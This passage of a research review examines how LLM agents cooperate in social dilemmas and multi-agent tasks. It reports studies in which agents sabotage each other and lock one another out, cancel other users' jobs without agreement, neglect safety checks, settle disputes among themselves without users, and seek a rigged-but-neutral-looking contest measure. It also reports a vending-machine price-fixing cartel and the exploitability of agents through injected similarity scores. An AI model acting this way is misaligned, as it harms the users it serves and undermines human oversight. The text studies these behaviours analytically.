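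The argument is controversial. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, and an agent's own cooperation is evidence that a partner that thinks alike will cooperate too. Causal decision theory considers only the action's effects. An agent's choice doesn't change its partner's, and defecting earns more whatever the partner has chosen, so causal decision theory recommends defecting even against an identical partner. The evidential argument is more persuasive for AI agents than for people, because two agents may run exactly the same model.

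Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the threshold is one half on either assumption. Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of them (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level.

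GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100% similarity. It reasoned that defecting was better whatever its partner chose, and that a partner thinking the same way would also defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, where it used the same argument.

A similarity score takes little effort to use and requires no enforcer or later rounds, but it is easy to fake. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise. Even so, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the random sequences matched completely. Anyone who can put a high score in another agent's prompt may therefore be able to exploit that agent.

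Honest similarity scores are also hard to produce. Scores based on how often two models gave the same answers to moral or personality questions recovered about 72% of the possible gain. Scores based on a test of expert knowledge, where the models' answers differed a lot, recovered 2%. This rose to 62% when the models instead read each other's answers and explanations on that test and judged the similarity themselves, apparently because they found each other's reasoning familiar even when the answers differed.

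Kundu and colleagues rank the scores from moral and personality questions just above mediation. But they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their 72% is below Tewolde and colleagues' figures for repetition (77%), mediation (83%) and contracts (84%), although the models differ. Similarity also had much less effect in a three-player public goods game, where only Gemini cooperated at high rates. Each player in that game has two partners, and if each partner has an even chance of making the same choice as the player, both do so only a quarter of the time.

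### Change the agents or the rules?

Tewolde and colleagues prefer to change the rules, because cooperative training and prompts work only if developers and users choose to apply them. In an ordinary dilemma, developers and users have a reason not to, since the more selfish agent earns more. A rule that makes cooperation more rewarding also works on selfish agents, and Tewolde and colleagues calculated that competition between models increased cooperation under such rules.

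But many encounters have nobody to enforce the rules. The anonymous assistants that overload an online service have no lasting identities, no record of each other's requests and no court. A contract also covers only the situations its writers foresaw. And good rules don't make up for an agent that plays poorly. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning obtained 87% of the possible gain, while GPT-4o obtained only 24%. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained to reciprocate could protect themselves without an enforcer, but they needed several rounds with the same partner.

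Where a platform can see every transaction and hold a deposit, changing the rules looks like the better choice, because it doesn't depend on how any agent was trained. Elsewhere, whether promises are worth believing still depends largely on the agents.

Better enforcement can also hurt people outside the agreement. In the vending-machine cartel that GPT-5.6 Sol undercut by a cent, an enforceable fine of more than $127 would have outweighed the gain from undercutting on sales of 300 bottles and kept the price up for customers. Whoever enforces agents' contracts would have to refuse to enforce some of them, as courts do with price-fixing agreements.

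## Do the findings hold with unfamiliar partners and in delegated work?

Most of the agents studied so far have played short games with stated payoffs, often with copies of themselves. An agent working for a customer will meet partners it knows nothing about, and it won't be told the payoffs. It may not even be clear which action counts as cooperating.

### A contest with unknown partners

The Concordia Contest, held in late 2024, tested whether agents could cooperate in situations and with partners that their designers had never seen. It ran on Concordia, a program in which a language model acts like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent describes in words what it wants to do, and the game master decides what happens. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, the announcement for entrants, lists promise-keeping, reciprocity, compromise and sanctioning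 among the skills the contest would test.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results for the 25 teams that submitted agents. The agents faced variations on five settings, which the organisers had labelled in advance with the skills they expected each to require:

| Setting | Situation | Main social skills expected |
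|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, following conventions |
| Pub | Friends with different favourites choose where to meet, and a pub may turn out to be closed | Persuasion, coordination |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation |
| Strike | Workers win higher wages if enough of them strike, but anyone who keeps working gets paid meanwhile | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
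| Two villages | Elders negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to satisfy their own villagers | Persuasion, negotiation |

Each agent played two roles. In the resident role, copies of the agent made up most of the group, alongside a few characters written by the organisers. In the visitor role, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others cooperated. In the strike, for example, a majority of copies may be able to stop work by agreeing among themselves, but a visitor has to judge whether the others will strike and perhaps persuade them to.

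Entrants practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents on 14 new ones with different places, group sizes and characters. A few of the new groups offered no real opportunity to cooperate, so an agent that cooperated with everyone would lose points.

Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, though agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario. The partners may account for some of the shortfall, because a visitor can't reach the theoretical maximum if they refuse to cooperate.

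Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a player gains points by beating others, and more points for beating strong ones. The same three agents ranked highest under other methods. But only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline agent, and most did about as well or worse.

Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. With only five settings, it's hard to be sure that these skills were the cause. For instance, every setting except haggling is labelled as calling for persuasion, so an apparent weakness at persuasion could partly reflect something else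 that made haggling easier.

Even so, the weakness is plausible. Copies of one model tend to find the same proposal reasonable, as the fishing agents in GovSim usually did when they agreed on a catch limit. A visitor has to convince agents that may see the situation differently, and respond when one of them breaks the agreement.

The contest results are better evidence about the code around language models than about the models themselves. Every entrant used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and supplied only the harness, which could store memories, do calculations or break a decision into steps. This was fair to teams with little money, but the model was small and sometimes produced irrelevant text, which limited what any team could achieve. Several entrants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, so they may have tuned their code too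 closely to the practice set. Models from late 2026 might avoid many of these failures, but nobody has published a rerun with them.

Newer models may also treat unfamiliar partners differently because they favor models of their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how far five models acted as if another model's interests mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family than for others. If that carries over to social dilemmas, tests with copies will overstate how well these two models cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Opus 4.8 was also more considerate when helping meant giving up less, and helping in a social dilemma always means giving something up.

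### One agent for everyone, or one each

When people delegate work, the unfamiliar partner is often another person's agent competing for the same resource. *Worse Together*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program published in autumn 2026, tested this situation in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In each scenario, several simulated users wanted something from a shared resource that couldn't satisfy them all. The study compared a single agent, called the coordinator, that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages.

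There were four kinds of resource. Researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs, and programmers shared a queue for getting their changes into a software release. Patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking. The teams did worse in all four. For the two Claude models, the scores in the first three, as percentages of the best possible result, were:

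| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the measure was whether the final order respected it. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the talking teams did.

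Talking helped a great deal with the computing budget, where silent Opus 5 teams scored 7% and silent Sonnet 5 teams 2%. Silent teams also rarely honoured the special request in group orders. In the clinic, however, silent teams did at least as well as talking ones for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases and talking ones in 70%. Clinic agents could all read the same calendar and patient notes, so they needed messages less.

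### Was it selfishness?

Little of the gap between separate agents and a coordinator seems to come from greed, even though it resembles the gap between defection and cooperation. In the computing environment, the bigger problem was agents that did nothing. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. This isn't free-riding, because an agent that starts no jobs gets nothing for its user. Teams also used part of the budget on work they never finished.

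The Claude agents in the clinic were, if anything, too considerate. Fitting in an urgent patient meant moving somebody else's routine appointment, which a selfish agent would have done. When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the patient on a later day instead of moving anyone. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered an alternative to an appointment, such as a place on a waiting list.

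For some models, scattered information explains more of the gap between teams and the coordinator. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded with 93% of patients and the coordinator with 97%. When the facts came in over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 57%, while the coordinator's fell only to 93%.

In group orders, an agent often placed the order before reading its messages. The special request was sent in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but the agent placing the order had seen it only 47 to 67% of the time. Part of that failure comes from the test harness, which let an agent check out before its messages were delivered. Messages also arrive late outside the test, but not necessarily as often.

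Some behaviour resembled defection. In the computing-budget scenario, the two GPT-5.6 models and Qwen3.8-max cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once in every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because it freed part of the budget for more valuable jobs. The best result for the group can therefore be unfair to one member, and a measure of collective welfare doesn't show this.

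Agents can do worse together than alone even when they share a goal. *CooperBench*, a test of coding agents, found that success fell by an average of 30% when agents worked together. Their messages were often vague or badly timed, and they broke commitments. So when a company sees its users' agents fail, the cause may not be a conflict of interest. To separate the effects of conflicting interests from those of poor coordination, *Worse Together* would also need to test teams of the same separate agents, all instructed to maximise the group's total.

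### Which remedies worked

*Worse Together* matches each remedy to a particular failure. For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users also did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

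In the release queue, agents mainly lacked a shared order of priority. Teams reached 97% of the best possible value when the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the least important change. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the priorities.

In the clinic, clearer instructions alone raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' scores. The researchers told agents to book a same-day visit, to act on relevant facts whoever supplied them, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The comparison with the coordinators isn't quite fair, because their scores come from runs without these extra instructions.

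Having a lead barely helped with group orders. In reruns of orders that had failed, 47% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded when only a lead could check out, compared with 46% when nothing had changed. A rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73% for Opus 5, and from 30% to 62% for Sonnet 5.

These results are encouraging for a company whose employees' agents share a budget or a calendar. They are less useful for competitors, who have no common manager to set priorities and little reason to trust one agent with all their requests. A shared coordinator could also make it easy for rival sellers to collude.

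### Work that mostly benefits someone else

A lead may help because it makes one agent responsible. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) studied teams of AI agents that built software, including a system for prioritising patients with possible sepsis, and wrote consulting proposals. Agents in a team were less likely than a single agent to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's job. Group chat and mutual criticism did not reliably fix this, but appointing a safety lead or having a coordinator publish safety requirements did.

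All the agents in such a team have the same task, but checking can still create a small social dilemma because the agent that checks does all the work while everyone shares the benefit. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) assigns points to the choice of whether to check. An agent can answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or pay a fee to find out about a danger that threatens only another agent and then post a warning. If the warning leads to a safe decision, the two agents gain 1 point between them, and the agent that posted the warning receives a fixed share of it.

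With a fee of 0.10, a selfish agent does better by investigating only if its share exceeds 0.45, because it gives up 0.35 and pays the 0.10 fee. The pair benefits whatever the share, because together they gain 1 point and lose only 0.45. An agent that investigates when its share is below 0.45 is therefore making a sacrifice for the group.

In a version with scripted partners, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the selfish rule almost exactly. It never investigated when the share was just below the threshold and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 investigated in 46% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%. When questioned, all three models could tell which choice gave them the higher payoff, so neither Claude model was simply miscalculating.

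Fable 5's generosity did not carry over to a closely related version in which its partner was another agent instead of a script. There it investigated only 56% of the time when investigating was free and 6% when the fee was 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. The two versions differ in several ways, including how they divide the reward, so the cause of the change is unclear. But a developer who had run only the first version would have expected nearly the opposite result.

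### A crowded queue

Anthropic's August 2026 study, which also reported the price-fixing agents and the copies that all defected at once, includes two experiments that look more like ordinary computer work. One is the overloaded job queue. In one run, the system received about 20,500 requests for each of the 117 jobs it accepted.

The agents probably faced a social dilemma. Suppose ten agents want places in a queue that picks requests at random. If each sends one request a second, each gets a tenth of the places. An agent that sends 30 a second while the others still send one gets 30 of every 39 places, or 77%. Once all ten send 30, each gets a tenth again, but the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of ten.

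Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted from a more restrained group, so how much the agents lost is unknown. If the limit was about 120 jobs, they wasted a lot of traffic but lost hardly any places. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on a protocol, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives. An agreed limit still wouldn't be binding, so the system might have to enforce it.

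### Three agents, three incompatible orders

In the other experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. Each copy had its own virtual machine and at first didn't know the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several Claude models.

With all the models, the agents soon took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, meaning that all three accepted some way of settling the matter. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent shut the others out by force or did not end. In some other episodes, all but one agent gave up.

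Despite being more capable, Mythos agents often locked the other agents out before negotiating with them. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 learned to make truces from training aimed at cooperation or got better at it as its general capabilities improved.

Agents that made a truce did so by leaving each other written notes, which first changed what they believed about each other. An agent that thinks an intruder is damaging its work has reason to defend that work, but one that learns the other agent is a colleague with different orders has reason to stop and ask. Many agents then apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked a person to decide. Removing the programs was more than talk, because it gave up an advantage and the others could probably check that it had happened.

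Apparently, agents could leave notes in every version of the experiment, so it doesn't measure how much communication contributed. The older models could have written the same notes. Anthropic attributes their failures to not considering what the other agents were trying to do, and an extra communication channel alone would not fix that.

### A dilemma or a plain conflict?

If the finished software can be in only one language, the choice of language is a plain conflict, since one user's success is the others' failure. How the agents settle the choice can still be a social dilemma. Suppose success is worth 9 to the user who gets it and nothing to the other two. If the agents draw lots, each user gets 3 on average. If all three fight, each still has one chance in three of winning, but the damage costs every user 2, which leaves 1 each. The average payoffs are:

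| Own choice | Others accept the draw | Others fight |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the draw | 3 | 0 |
| Fight | 9 | 1 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. (They narrowly fail Leibo and colleagues' stricter test, because one winner and two losers get 9 in total, the same as three agents that accept the draw.) If the damage were greater than 3, an all-out fight would be worse than giving in, and the payoffs would be ordered as in snowdrift.

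A selfish agent might promise to respect the draw, but once it had lost, it would do better by fighting. In several Mythos 5 episodes the agents did hold a contest to compare how well the software ran in each language, and the losers kept their word. They were evidently not acting purely selfishly on behalf of their users. Before the contest, though, the agent working in Rust had looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

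*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, objects that such a truce may not be good for the users. The contest left two of the three users without what they had asked for, and the agents had decided this among themselves. Asking a person was the better way to end the fight, because the users might have had reasons for their choice of language that no speed test would capture. Counting truces scores both endings as equally successful.

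### How artificial are these tests?

Researchers set up the conflict between the three agents by issuing contradictory orders, giving each agent enough access to interfere with the others, and letting them continue for hours. In a well-run company, somebody would probably notice the contradiction sooner, and fewer agents would be able to lock out another. The agents were also identical copies. Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ more in their behavior because they will have different histories and run on different models.

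*Worse Together* has a similar limit. Its users were simulated, language models helped write every scenario, and each scenario was designed to include a shortage. The study can therefore show what goes wrong when agents compete for a resource, but not how often they will compete. More realistic tests would be expensive, since running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 teams that could talk already took about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

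But the situations have real counterparts. Anthropic based the experiment with incompatible orders on behaviour it had seen in real use, although it gives no details. Some products already bring different people's agents together. According to the researchers' November 2026 summary of *Worse Together*, several people's agents can add to one DoorDash group order, and agents from different companies can work in the same Slack channels.

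Asking a person to settle a dispute may also become harder as agents do more of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an early and unusually heavy user of AI, so these figures don't describe a typical firm.

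Two trials with real people and real goods went fairly well. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bargained over employees' belongings on their behalf for a week in December 2025 and made 186 deals. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) did the same with books that employees wanted to give away. After each agent talked to its user for about five minutes, its ranking of books agreed with the user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what their users wanted.

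This resembles the failures in the clinic and the group orders more than it resembles defection. But colleagues swapping unwanted books have little reason to cheat, and nobody loses much from a bad trade. The trials are good evidence that agents can bargain for people, but weak evidence of how agents would behave if breaking a promise were worth real money.

More serious cases have also occurred outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* uses them to argue that a group of agents may lack safety properties that each of its members has. These incidents were noticed because something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents fail either. To measure that, researchers would need records from services that many users' agents share, including records of days when the agents kept to their limits.
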